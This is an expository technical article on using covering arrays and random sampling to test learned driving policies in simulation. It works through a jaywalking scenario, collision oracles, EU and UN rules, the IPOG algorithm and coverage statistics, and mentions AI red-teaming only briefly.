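# Covering arrays and random sampling for testing learned driving policies, and what coverage guarantees would mean for AI red-teaming

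## How driving policies are tested with parameterised scenarios

A covering array is a compact table of tests. Each row sets a value for every adjustable feature of the system under test, and together the rows include every combination of values for any t features, where t is a small number such as 2 or 3. Software testers use covering arrays when a program has too many combinations of settings to test them all, and researchers have also applied them to self-driving cars. A simpler alternative is random sampling, which draws each test independently from a stated probability distribution. Both methods produce a count of tests and a count of failures, but what testers can conclude from those counts depends on how they chose the tests. Drawing conclusions is harder when the system learned its behaviour from data. The same problem arises in red-teaming, the deliberate probing of an AI model for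 harmful or unwanted behaviour, because nobody can test a chatbot on every combination of topic, language and phrasing.

### Hand-written, partly learned and learned systems

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the usual automated driving system into four modules. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Perception identifies lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and people in the data. Planning predicts where those vehicles and people will go and chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking commands. Neural networks do most of the detection, planning mixes networks with classical path-finding algorithms, and control relies on standard feedback formulas. Some systems instead have an end-to-end design, in which a single trained model converts sensor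 data into control commands without producing a separate list of objects or a planned path.

How a driving policy can be tested depends on how much of its behaviour an engineer wrote down. In a hand-written emergency braking function, the engineer states the rule, such as to brake fully whenever the time left before impact falls below a threshold. A colleague can read the rule, list the variables it uses and look for a branch that contains a mistake, perhaps one that runs only in fog and at high speed.

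A learned driving policy has no such rule to read. The term covers any driving system, or the decision-making part of one, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The policy's response to a given street depends on a very large number of weights that nobody set individually. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) give the example of AlexNet, an early image classifier that has 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million images. They add that describing what such a network does is in some ways as hard as describing its training data.

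Many driving systems combine a learned component with hand-written code. For example, a network may detect pedestrians while a hand-written controller decides when to brake. The tester can read the controller's code, and a mistake by the network causes a crash only if the controller fails to compensate. A fully learned policy has no hand-written controller to inspect or to compensate for mistakes, so the tester has little to go on except the policy's behaviour in the situations tried.

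### The jaywalking scene

Because trials on real roads are expensive, most research on whole driving systems uses simulators. The unit of such testing is the scenario. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines a scenario as a sequence or combination of situations for assessing a system against its safety requirements. "A pedestrian crosses outside the crosswalk" is a scenario, but a simulator cannot run it until a tester specifies details such as how fast the pedestrian walks, what the weather is and where the cars are. Each of these features is a scenario parameter, and each value in the finite set that the tester allows for it is a level. A scenario is concrete once every parameter has been assigned a level.

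Tuncali and colleagues built a scene small enough to count by hand. The ego car (the usual name for the vehicle under test) drives along a one-way road with other cars in the lanes to its left and right. Five of those are parked. A sixth, Vehicle 2, has stopped for two pedestrians on a crosswalk. Another pedestrian steps out between Vehicles 4 and 5, crosses in front of the ego car as far as the leftmost lane, then turns round and walks back to the right-hand sidewalk. That much is the same in every run. Sixteen other features vary:

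| Feature of the scene | Parameters | Levels of each |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of Vehicles 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 (red, green, blue, white, black) |
| Car model of Vehicles 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Colour of the jaywalker's shirt and of the trousers | 2 | 5 (the same colours) |
| Fog | 1 | 2 (present, absent) |
| Starting position of the ego car along the road | 1 | 4 |
| Position of Vehicle 1 along the road | 1 | 4 |
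| Walking speed of the jaywalker | 1 | 4 |

The researchers varied the colours because the Tuncali system finds pedestrians with a neural network that works on camera images. They suspected that such a network might be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties, because of its training data or its structure. A hand-written braking rule would not use shirt colour. The choice of which parameters to vary therefore depends on a guess about how the system can go wrong.

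Unlike the other parameters, the two positions and the walking speed are continuous, so the tester has to reduce each range to a few values before it fits in a table. With four levels of walking speed, the simulator runs those four speeds and none in between. The end points matter too, because a top level of 5 km/h would leave out pedestrians who run. Under the European Commission regulation, a manufacturer must back its assumptions with evidence such as accident data or recorded driving, and the values for critical scenarios should not be limited to those already on record.

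The input model consists of the parameters, their levels and any constraints, which are rules that exclude impossible combinations. If the tester added a seventeenth parameter for whether the jaywalker is present, shirt colour would mean nothing when the jaywalker was absent, and a constraint would remove the redundant variants. Another constraint might exclude any position of Vehicle 1 that overlaps a neighbouring car. Tuncali and colleagues state no constraints, so every combination of levels in the table counts as a possible test. Making a constraint too strict is worse than making it too loose, which only wastes some runs. An overly strict constraint removes situations that happen on real streets, and the tester can't tell from the results that they are missing.

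Everything outside the input model stays as the simulation's builder set it. In the jaywalking scene, this includes the height of the sun and the colour of Vehicle 6.

### Running a test and judging it

In each run of the scene, the robotics simulator Webots draws the street as a camera at the front of the ego car would record it. SqueezeDet, a small neural network, marks the vehicles and pedestrians in the image with boxes and gives a probability for each label. A hand-written controller converts the boxes into positions on the road, and a tracking algorithm estimates where the objects are heading. The controller holds the throttle constant unless it predicts a collision, in which case it brakes as hard as it can. If the predicted time to collision is short enough, it also steers away. The simulator moves the car accordingly and draws the next image, and the process repeats.

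Engineers call this closed-loop testing because each output of the system changes its next input. If the network misses a pedestrian in one frame but detects them a moment later, the miss may have no effect. If it misses them for longer, the car may get too close for braking to help. Testing the detector on a fixed set of photographs would count the missed detections in both cases but would not show which of them leads to an accident.

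The jaywalking system has only one learned component, so it should not be taken to represent learned policies in general. Its only sensor is the camera, whereas an ordinary automated car also has radar or lidar, so according to the researchers it probably depends more heavily on the image network than an ordinary car would.

At the end of a run, something must decide whether the car passed, which testers call the oracle. The oracle needs expected results to judge the run against. *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a document from the British standards body BSI, lists these results as a necessary part of a test case, along with inputs and steps.

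The oracle in the jaywalking scene is a collision rule: whenever the ego car is moving faster than a small threshold speed, no object in the corridor ahead may come closer to the front bumper than a small threshold distance. A pedestrian who walks into a stationary car therefore causes no failure. Tuncali and colleagues write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time, which lets software compute a number for each run as well as a pass or fail result. The number is positive if the car obeyed the rule and negative if the car broke it. Values near zero mean the car barely missed something or touched it at very low speed.

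The other common measure is time to collision, which is the time until impact if everybody kept to their present speed and path. For a car closing on another ahead, it equals the gap divided by the difference in speed, so a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres a second gives two seconds. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the European Commission regulation divides the car's distance from the pedestrian's line of movement by the car's speed. A tester can then fail any run in which the value drops below, say, one second, which catches near misses that a collision rule would pass. The measure is limited because it assumes constant motion. The jaywalker in the scene turns round halfway, and a time to collision calculated just before that does not reflect the turn.

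Some collisions no driver could prevent, and an oracle that counts them as failures blames the system for the physics. EU law deals with this through a minimum time to collision. When another road user cuts into the lane, an automated car must avoid the collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β the car's maximum deceleration, ρ the delay before it starts braking and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force. For a car whose passengers are all seated and belted, the regulation assumes 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h the limit comes to 1.64 seconds, and at 10 km/h to 0.48. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

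The European requirement has separate rules for crossing pedestrians. In town and on rural roads, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car need only slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact. The jaywalker steps out from between two vehicles. If these count as an obstruction, a car that braked from 50 to 25 km/h and then struck the pedestrian would meet the European requirement but fail Tuncali and colleagues' rule. The first question about a reported clean run is therefore which oracle the tester used.

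### Too many combinations

Regulators have begun to ask how much of the range of possible situations a manufacturer has tested. The EU regulation sets a minimum list of scenarios and requires manufacturers to generate more "to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations". The United Nations (2026) sent a draft worldwide regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, to the parties of the underlying treaty on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, writes in its commentary *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that manufacturers will have to document the method, metrics and targets by which they judge their coverage to be reasonable. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for explaining the UN text, suggests measuring coverage by operating environment,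 driving competency, type of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, and acknowledges that none of these is enough on its own.

Covering everything is out of the question even for one street. Twelve parameters with five levels, one with two and three with four give

5¹² × 2 × 4³ = 31,250,000,000

combinations. At one simulation a second, a computer would need about 990 years to run them all. A thousand computers would finish in a year, but the gain does not last, because five more parameters with five levels each would multiply the work by 3,125. Tuncali and colleagues allowed 200 simulations for each trial of a testing method, which is one for every 156 million combinations. And the 31 billion already leave out every walking speed between the four in the table.

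Testers can avoid running every combination of all sixteen parameters in two practical ways. The first is to cover every combination of a few parameters at a time, such as every pair. Fog with a white Vehicle 2 is one of the scene's 2,562 pairs of levels. Each run contains 120 pairs, one for each way of choosing two parameters out of sixteen, so a small number of runs can include them all. The covering array for this scene has 47 rows, one per run. The second way is to draw the settings at random. This doesn't guarantee that any particular pair is tested, but it lets the tester use statistics to estimate how often the system fails.

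Suppose that 47 runs chosen in one of these ways all end without a collision. If the tester used the covering array, the runs included every pair of levels at least once. The result counts against any fault that a single pair is enough to trigger, whatever the values of the other fourteen parameters. It does not exclude a fault that needs three particular levels together, or one that depends on something missing from the table, such as the way the jaywalker walks. If the tester drew the 47 runs at random, the result limits how common failures can be, however many parameters they involve. This limit applies only to scenarios drawn from the same distribution, and real streets may have a different mix of fog and fast walkers. How much a tester can conclude about a policy whose rules no engineer wrote therefore depends on whether single pairs trigger its failures (for the array) or whether the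 test distribution matches real streets (for random sampling).

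## How covering arrays are built and what they guarantee

A covering array, written CA(N; t, k, v), has N rows and k columns, one column for each parameter. Each parameter has v levels. In any t columns, each of the vᵗ possible combinations of levels appears in at least one row, and t is called the strength of the array. The parameters of real scenes seldom all have the same number of levels, so testers also use mixed-level arrays, in which a list v₁, …, vₖ replaces the single v. At strength 2, for example, a column with five levels and a column with four must together include all 20 combinations of their levels.

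### A 13-row array

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei print an array CA(13; 3, 10, 2) in *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*. Its 13 tests contain every combination of levels for any three of ten parameters, where each parameter has two levels, such as off (0) and on (1). Testing every combination of all ten would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests. Each digit in the table below is the level of one parameter, in order, and the last three parameters are in a separate column.

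| Test | Parameters 1 to 7 | Parameters 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000000 | 000 |
| 2 | 1111111 | 111 |
| 3 | 1110100 | 001 |
| 4 | 1011010 | 100 |
| 5 | 1000111 | 000 |
| 6 | 0110010 | 010 |
| 7 | 0010101 | 110 |
| 8 | 1101001 | 010 |
| 9 | 0001110 | 011 |
| 10 | 0011001 | 001 |
| 11 | 0101100 | 100 |
| 12 | 1000000 | 111 |
| 13 | 0100011 | 101 |

The property holds for parameters 8, 9 and 10, for example, because all eight combinations of their values appear: 000 in tests 1 and 5, 001 in 3 and 10, 010 in 6 and 8, 011 in 9, 100 in 4 and 11, 101 in 13, 110 in 7, and 111 in 2 and 12. There are 120 ways to choose three columns out of ten, so the array has 960 combinations to cover, and a single wrong digit can leave several uncovered. The figure in Kuhn and colleagues' paper contains such an error, a 0 for parameter 8 in test 7 where the table above has a 1. With the 0, the array would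 miss the combination 110 for parameters 8, 9 and 10, and eleven more combinations in other sets of three columns.

### Why 47 tests hold 2,562 pairs

The jaywalking scene, with twelve five-level parameters, three four-level ones and fog, needs a mixed-level array of strength 2. Its pairs of levels add up as follows:

| Kind of parameter pair | Parameter pairs | Level pairs in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
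| Five-level with five-level | 66 | 25 | 1,650 |
| Five-level with fog | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Five-level with four-level | 36 | 20 | 720 |
| Fog with four-level | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Four-level with four-level | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| All | 120 | | 2,562 |

Each run contains 120 level pairs, so forty-seven runs contain 47 × 120 = 5,640, counting repeats. Each of the 2,562 distinct pairs therefore appears a little more than twice on average.

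Two five-level parameters have 25 combinations, and each run can contain only one of them, so any array for this scene needs at least 25 rows. The 22 runs estimated by dividing 2,562 by 120 are therefore too few.

Even 25 rows are too few for twelve five-level columns. With exactly 25 rows, each pair of columns would have to show every combination exactly once, and each level would appear five times in its column. Call the levels in the first row 0. No other row could contain two 0s, since that pair has already appeared. But each column needs four more 0s, all in different rows from those of the other columns, so twelve columns need 48 further rows, and only 24 remain. By the same count, at most six five-level columns fit into 25 rows. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) reports a computer search that fit twelve five-level columns into 38 rows, one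 fewer than the previous record. By comparison, 47 rows for all sixteen parameters is a respectable result.

### Building an array one parameter at a time

Tuncali and colleagues generated their 47 rows with ACTS, a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ACTS uses an algorithm called IPOG (In-Parameter-Order-General), which builds a complete array for the first t parameters and then adds the others one by one, repairing the array after each addition.

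In *IPOG*, Lei, Kacker and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on four parameters at strength 3. P1, P2 and P3 have levels 0 and 1, while P4 has levels 0, 1 and 2. The algorithm starts with the eight combinations of P1, P2 and P3, which are tests 1 to 8 in the table below with the P4 column still empty.

Adding P4 creates 36 new three-way combinations to cover, twelve for each of the groups P1-P2-P4, P1-P3-P4 and P2-P3-P4. In a step called horizontal growth, the algorithm goes through the existing tests in order and gives each one the level of P4 that covers the most missing combinations. For example, test 4 has P1 = 0, P2 = 1 and P3 = 1. The algorithm sets its P4 to 0, which covers three missing combinations. Setting it to 1 would cover only two, because test 2 already contains P1 = 0, P3 = 1 and P4 = 1.

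| Test | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Step that completed the row | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | horizontal growth | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | horizontal growth | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | horizontal growth | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | horizontal growth | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | horizontal growth | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | horizontal growth | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | horizontal growth | 3 |
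| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | horizontal growth | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | vertical growth | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | vertical growth | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | vertical growth | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | vertical growth | 2 |
| 13 | free | 0 | 0 | 2 | vertical growth | 1 |
| 14 | free | 1 | 1 | 2 | vertical growth | 1 |

Horizontal growth covers 24 of the 36 combinations. Vertical growth covers the other twelve, adding rows where needed. No existing row can accommodate the missing combination P1 = 1, P2 = 0, P4 = 0, so the algorithm adds test 9 with those three levels and leaves P3 free. Setting P3 to 1 in test 9 then covers another missing combination, P2 = 0, P3 = 1, P4 = 0, without adding another row. Once every combination is covered, tests 13 and 14 still have a free entry for P1, which can take any level without reducing coverage. Kuhn and colleagues suggest filling such entries at random,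 because the rows then cover more higher-strength combinations than they would with a constant.

The result has 14 rows, compared with 24 for every combination of the four parameters, but 12 rows are enough. A 12-row array combines P4 = 0 with 000, 011, 101 and 110 for the other three parameters, P4 = 1 with the remaining four combinations, and P4 = 2 with either group. IPOG doesn't find this array because it never revisits a choice that looked best at the time. In exchange, it is fast, and it accepts any mixture of levels.

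### Constraints

A generator has to satisfy the constraints in the input model and still cover every combination they allow. Tsuchiya (2019), in *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a printer that has three paper sizes, three feed trays and three paper types. If every combination works, nine tests cover all 27 pairs of values. But if the printer takes B4 paper only from the bypass tray, and the bypass tray does not take thick paper, then the printer cannot use thick B4 paper at all, even though neither constraint rules out that pair on its own.

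Deleting the tests that break a rule can leave some values untested. In Tsuchiya's set of nine tests, all three that use B4 paper break a rule, so deleting them would mean B4 is never tested.

Together, the two rules also exclude B4 with thick paper, because B4 requires the bypass tray and the bypass tray excludes thick paper. A generator that checked each rule separately would keep trying to cover that pair. It has to check whether any choice of values for the remaining parameters would complete a partial row without breaking a rule. IPOG runs this check when it lists the combinations to cover, when it picks a level in horizontal growth, and when it changes or adds a row in vertical growth. These checks can take up most of the running time. Tsuchiya compared several ways of doing them on 62 test problems and usually got the fastest results by storing the rules as a decision diagram, a graph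 that the program follows from one yes-or-no choice to the next.

The printer's rules leave 23 possible pairs, and Tsuchiya's program covers them with ten tests. Without the rules, the printer had 27 pairs but needed only nine tests. Constraints reduce the number of combinations to cover, but they also limit which ones can share a test.

### How the size grows

Kuhn and colleagues ran IPOG for ten parameters with different numbers of levels:

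| Levels of each parameter | Rows at t = 2 | Rows at t = 3 | Rows at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 42 |
| 4 | 30 | 151 | 657 |
| 6 | 66 | 532 | 3,843 |
| 8 | 117 | 1,214 | 12,010 |
| 10 | 172 | 2,367 | 29,231 |

Any t parameters with v levels each have vᵗ combinations, and each combination needs its own row. With ten levels, a covering array therefore needs at least 100 rows for pairs, 1,000 for triples and 10,000 for combinations of four. IPOG needs roughly two to three times as many. At one simulation a second, its 29,231 rows for combinations of four take about eight hours, while all ten billion combinations of ten parameters would take more than 300 years.

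Extra parameters add far fewer rows than extra levels or extra strength. Doubling the number of ten-level parameters from ten to twenty increases the pairwise array from 172 rows to only 215, because the number of rows grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A tester can therefore usually include a parameter that may not matter, such as the colour of the jaywalker's trousers, without adding many tests, whereas dividing the walking speed into twenty levels instead of four would add many more.

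Arrays smaller than IPOG's often exist. For pairwise coverage (strength 2), Colbourn and colleagues fitted up to eleven ten-level parameters into 116 rows, while IPOG used 172 rows for ten such parameters. Finding the smallest pairwise array for an arbitrary set of parameters is NP-complete (Lei 2005, *In-Parameter-Order*), so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

Mathematicians have fully worked out the minimum number of rows only for special cases. One is covering all pairs of values among k two-level parameters. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) quotes a 1970s formula for this case. The minimum is the smallest N that gives at least k ways to choose ⌈N/2⌉ things from N − 1. Nine parameters need six rows, since there are ten ways to choose three things from five.

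The tests in which parameter 1 is 0 must contain every pair of levels of the other nine parameters, and so must the tests in which it is 1. By the formula, each group needs at least six tests, so a three-way array for ten two-level parameters needs at least twelve. The array printed above has thirteen, but test 1 can be removed because the other twelve still contain all 960 combinations.

Slightly larger cases are far harder. Mathematicians had known since the early 1990s that 18 rows are enough to cover all triples of twenty two-level parameters, but they could not rule out 17. After a computation that took almost 512 days, Hiess and Kampel showed that 17 rows are too few even for seventeen parameters. Together with the argument about splitting the rows, this computation settled five minimum sizes.

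Testers do not always get the smallest known arrays. *Towards Accessibility of Covering Arrays for Practitioners of Combinatorial Testing* (Grömping, 2025) reports that the arrays in NIST's online library, which date from 2008, are often considerably larger than the best known. In an extreme case, for 1,051 three-level parameters at strength 4, a commercial search program returned 30,777 rows where a mathematical construction gives 1,051. The standard tables of best-known sizes, which the mathematician Charles Colbourn kept for many years, ended in 2025 when he retired and his university redesigned its website, according to *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026). A larger array takes more simulation time but gives the same guarantee, and its extra rows happen to cover more combinations of higher strength.

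### The exact guarantee

If the system fails every test that contains a particular combination of at most t listed levels, then it fails at least one row of a covering array of strength t. By definition, every combination of t levels from different parameters appears in some row. A smaller combination can be extended to t levels by adding levels of other parameters, so it appears in some row too. Therefore, if every row passes and the oracle makes no mistakes, no combination of at most t listed levels always leads to failure.

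The guarantee holds regardless of how often the combination occurs on the road or whether the tester suspected it beforehand. But it depends on several conditions that are not obvious from the phrase "all pairs tested".

The most demanding condition is that the combination must cause a failure every time, whatever the levels of the other parameters. In one run from the covering array, Tuncali and colleagues saw the network fail to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the run counted as a pass because the levels of the other parameters allowed the ego car to steer around it. Chance can also hide a fault. If fog together with a white Vehicle 2 leads to a collision in only half of the runs that contain both, and the array contains this pair once, the test has a 50% chance of missing the fault.

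A simulation that ends early may also leave some pairs in its row untested. If the ego car hits a parked vehicle before the jaywalker steps out, no pair involving the colour of the jaywalker's shirt has been tested, even though those pairs count as covered. The tester therefore has to rerun the failed rows after repairing a fault. The other rows need rerunning too, because repairing a learned component usually means further training, which can change its behaviour anywhere.

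The oracle must then detect the failure, but a collision rule would not catch a near miss. The constraints must also allow the combination, and each of its values must be a level in the input model, which has only four walking speeds.

A covering array of strength t does not guarantee coverage of combinations of more than t parameters. Any three five-level parameters have 125 combinations of values, and 47 runs can include at most 47 of them, so the array misses at least 78. If one of the missing combinations causes a collision, it does so in 250 million of the scene's 31 billion possible configurations, and all 47 runs can still pass.

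### Finding the guilty combination

When a test fails, the array does not show which of that test's combinations caused the failure. In the 13-row array, 35 three-way combinations appear only in test 7, so if that is the only test that fails, any of them could be the cause.

Locating arrays are covering arrays that remove this ambiguity by requiring any two different combinations to appear in different sets of rows. Each combination, if faulty, would then produce its own pattern of passes and failures, so the tester can identify the faulty one by matching its pattern to the results. If several combinations may be faulty at once, the designer sets a maximum number d, and every possible set of up to d faulty combinations must produce a distinct pattern. Hiess and Kampel mention screening wireless networks as an application.

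Detecting arrays meet a stricter requirement, which makes the results easier to interpret. For any set of up to d faulty combinations, every non-faulty combination must appear in at least one row that contains none of the faulty ones. That row passes, so the tester can rule out every combination that appears in a passing row, and the remaining combinations are the faulty ones. Both kinds of array need more rows than an ordinary covering array of the same strength. They also depend heavily on a faulty combination causing a failure every time it is tested, because a single pass in a row that contains it is enough to rule it out.

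### Measuring the coverage of any set of tests

A manufacturer that already has thousands of tests may not want to start again with a covering array. It can instead count how many t-way combinations those tests contain. That count, as a share of all possible t-way combinations, is the test set's combinatorial coverage. A covering array of strength t is a test set with 100% t-way coverage.

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, gives an example with four parameters (a, b, c and d) that each take the value 0 or 1, and four tests (0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111). Each of the six pairs of parameters has four possible combinations of values, making 24 in all, and the tests cover 19 of them, or 79%. A stricter measure counts only the pairs of parameters for which all four combinations appear. Only b with d and c with d qualify, so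 the same tests score 33%. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which measure it uses.

We can also use the count to choose which tests to add. Three of the five missing combinations fit into the single test 1110. The other two are those in which b and c take different levels, and each needs its own test. The completed set has seven tests, whereas an array built from scratch would need five.

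High coverage percentages can be easier to reach than they seem. A tester could run one test with every two-level parameter at its default, then one more test for each parameter, changing only that parameter. Kuhn and colleagues show that this always covers 75% of the pairs of values, however many parameters there are. The remaining 25% are the pairs where both parameters differ from their defaults, and testers use pairwise arrays to cover these cases.

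NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016), a web page that the institute still updates, collects measurements of industrial test sets whose designers did not use covering arrays:

| Test set | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94.0% | 83.1% | 66.8% | 53.6% |
| Spacecraft component control | 96.2% | 91.7% | 81.9% | 65.8% |
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 69.7% |
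| Train control | 83.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% | 18.0% |

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that the spacecraft control set has 7,489 tests over 82 variables, 75 of which have two levels. Engineers designed it carefully to check normal operation and a range of fault scenarios, but it left out 6% of the pairs. The variables with the most levels have six, so a full pairwise array needs at least 36 tests. The engineers' much larger set was not wasteful, because it also covered more than half of all five-way combinations and checked behaviour that a pairwise array would not have targeted. But nobody could have known from the number of tests alone that some pairs were missing. Six test sets for data analytics software, at the low end of NIST's list, covered between 12% and 65% of their pairs.

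Kuhn and colleagues write that testers can be confident that software "works correctly for input combinations contained in passing tests". This is true of a complete test if the same input always produces the same result, but it goes too far for a pair within the test. A pass shows only that the pair does not always cause a failure. The coverage percentage also depends on the input model. If the tester of the jaywalking scene had listed two walking speeds instead of four, the scene would have had 2,422 pairs instead of 2,562, and a set of tests could have covered 100% of them without the pedestrian ever walking at either of the omitted speeds.

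## What random sampling covers and what it can prove

Tests drawn at random also contain many t-way combinations, even though the tester did not plan for any of them. Suppose the tester chooses the level of each parameter independently and gives every level the same chance. If each parameter has v levels, one test contains a particular t-way combination with probability v⁻ᵗ and lacks it with probability 1 − v⁻ᵗ. The chance that n independent tests all lack it is (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ⁿ, so at least one of them contains it with probability

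1 − (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ⁿ

If the parameters have different numbers of levels, the chance that a test includes a given combination is the product of the chances of its individual levels, instead of v⁻ᵗ. In the jaywalking scene, for example, each test has a 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 chance of combining fog with a white Vehicle 2.

### Random tests in the jaywalking scene

The covering array for the jaywalking scene contains all 2,562 pairs of levels in 47 rows. Applying the formula to each kind of pair shows how many of them 47 random tests would miss:

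| Kind of pair | Level pairs | Chance of a given pair in one test | Chance that 47 tests all lack it | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level with five-level | 1,650 | 1 in 25 | 14.7% | 242.2 |
| Five-level with four-level | 720 | 1 in 20 | 9.0% | 64.6 |
| Four-level with four-level | 48 | 1 in 16 | 4.8% | 2.3 |
| Five-level with fog | 120 | 1 in 10 | 0.7% | 0.8 |
| Four-level with fog | 24 | 1 in 8 | 0.2% | 0.05 |
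| All | 2,562 | | | 310 |

On average, 47 random tests contain about 88% of the pairs and miss about 310. Most of the missing pairs combine two five-level parameters, such as the colour of a vehicle and the colour of the jaywalker's shirt.

The number of missed pairs falls quickly at first as random tests are added. Doubling the tests to 94 leaves about 41 pairs missed on average, and tripling them to 141 leaves about six. Tuncali and colleagues allowed 200 simulations for each trial. Drawing all 200 at random would miss half a pair on average, so it would often cover every pair.

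The tester needs about 256 tests to be fairly sure of covering every pair. The probability that at least one of the 2,562 pairs is missing is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being missing, a rule called the union bound. That sum equals the average number of missing pairs, which falls to 0.049 at 256 tests, so there is at least a 95% chance that no pair is missing.

The last few pairs take so long because most new tests repeat pairs that earlier tests contained. In *Random testing*, Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand (2012) analysed how long random testing needs on average to reach a list of coverage targets. The underlying calculation is the coupon collector's problem of how many packets a person must buy to collect every card in a series. Covering every combination of two five-level parameters takes 25 planned tests but about 95 random ones on average, including 25 to find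 the last missing combination.

### Random test sets of the same size

Kuhn and colleagues measured the difference for sixty arrays built with IPOG. For each one they drew 100 random test sets of the same size and averaged their coverage. They also recorded how many random tests it took to reach 100%. A few of their results:

| Parameters | Levels of each | Strength | Rows in the array | Coverage of as many random tests | Random tests for full coverage |
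|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 94.1% | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 172 | 82.1% | 808 |
| 25 | 10 | 2 | 229 | 90.0% | 1,031 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 151 | 90.6% | 914 |
| 25 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 98.5% | 70 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 29,231 | 94.6% | 137,590 |
| 25 | 10 | 4 | 54,856 | 99.6% | 191,910 |

Across all sixty, random sets of equal size covered between 82.1% and 99.6% of the combinations. Full coverage took on average 3.9 times as many random tests as array rows at t = 2, 3.8 times at t = 3 and 3.2 times at t = 4. The coverage figures agree well with the formula, which gives 94.4% for the first row of the table and 82.2% for the second. The full-coverage figures are more erratic. The 914 tests for ten four-level parameters are about six times the size of the array, the highest ratio Kuhn and colleagues found. The formula puts the average near 600, so their random draw was probably unlucky.

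Random testing compares best with covering arrays when each parameter has two levels. It then needed about twice as many tests as the covering array to reach pairwise coverage, compared with 4.7 times as many for ten-level parameters. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that this explains why some earlier experiments found no advantage for covering arrays, since nearly all the settings in the programs tested were on-off switches.

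The gap left by 88% coverage matters more when the system has several faults. If each of five independent faults needs its own pair, 47 random tests in the jaywalking scene contain all five pairs only about half the time (0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53). Coverage seems to be a reasonable guide to how many faults a test set will find, at least in ordinary software. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects and concluded that the share of combinations covered is a valid predictor of fault detection.

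An array's advantage over random tests depends on how many parameters the fault involves. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* (2015) compared the methods by how often they hit the smallest combination that triggers a failure. When that combination involved exactly t parameters, arrays of strength t typically did 10% to 30% better than random tests. The difference was much smaller when it involved fewer parameters. This matches the formula, since 151 random tests of four-level parameters have a 91% chance of containing a given triple but a 99.99% chance of containing a given pair. For combinations of more than t parameters, the array might have no advantage. In Kuhn and colleagues' trial on a network simulator, a pairwise array found slightly fewer deadlocks than random tests did.

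### Why small covering arrays exist

The same count of missing combinations proves that small covering arrays exist, without constructing one. There are C(k, t) ways to choose t parameters out of k, and each choice has vᵗ combinations of levels. If somebody fills a table of N rows at random, the average number of combinations it lacks is therefore

C(k, t) vᵗ (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ

If this average is below 1, at least one table must be missing no combinations, because each table is missing a whole number of them. That table is a covering array.

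For ten two-level parameters at strength 3, the average number of combinations missing from N random rows is 960 × (7/8)ᴺ, which first drops below 1 at N = 52. The 13-row array in the previous section is a quarter of that size. For the jaywalking scene, the same argument gives 184 rows, while ACTS built an array with 47. The method uses more rows than necessary because it relies on what a typical random table covers, while a good generator picks each row for the combinations it adds.

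Its real value is in showing how the size grows. Solving for N gives

N > ln(C(k, t) vᵗ) / ln(vᵗ / (vᵗ − 1))

The numerator is at most t ln(kv), and dividing by the denominator is nearly the same as multiplying by vᵗ. Roughly vᵗ × t × ln(kv) rows therefore suffice, and this number grows logarithmically with the number of parameters.

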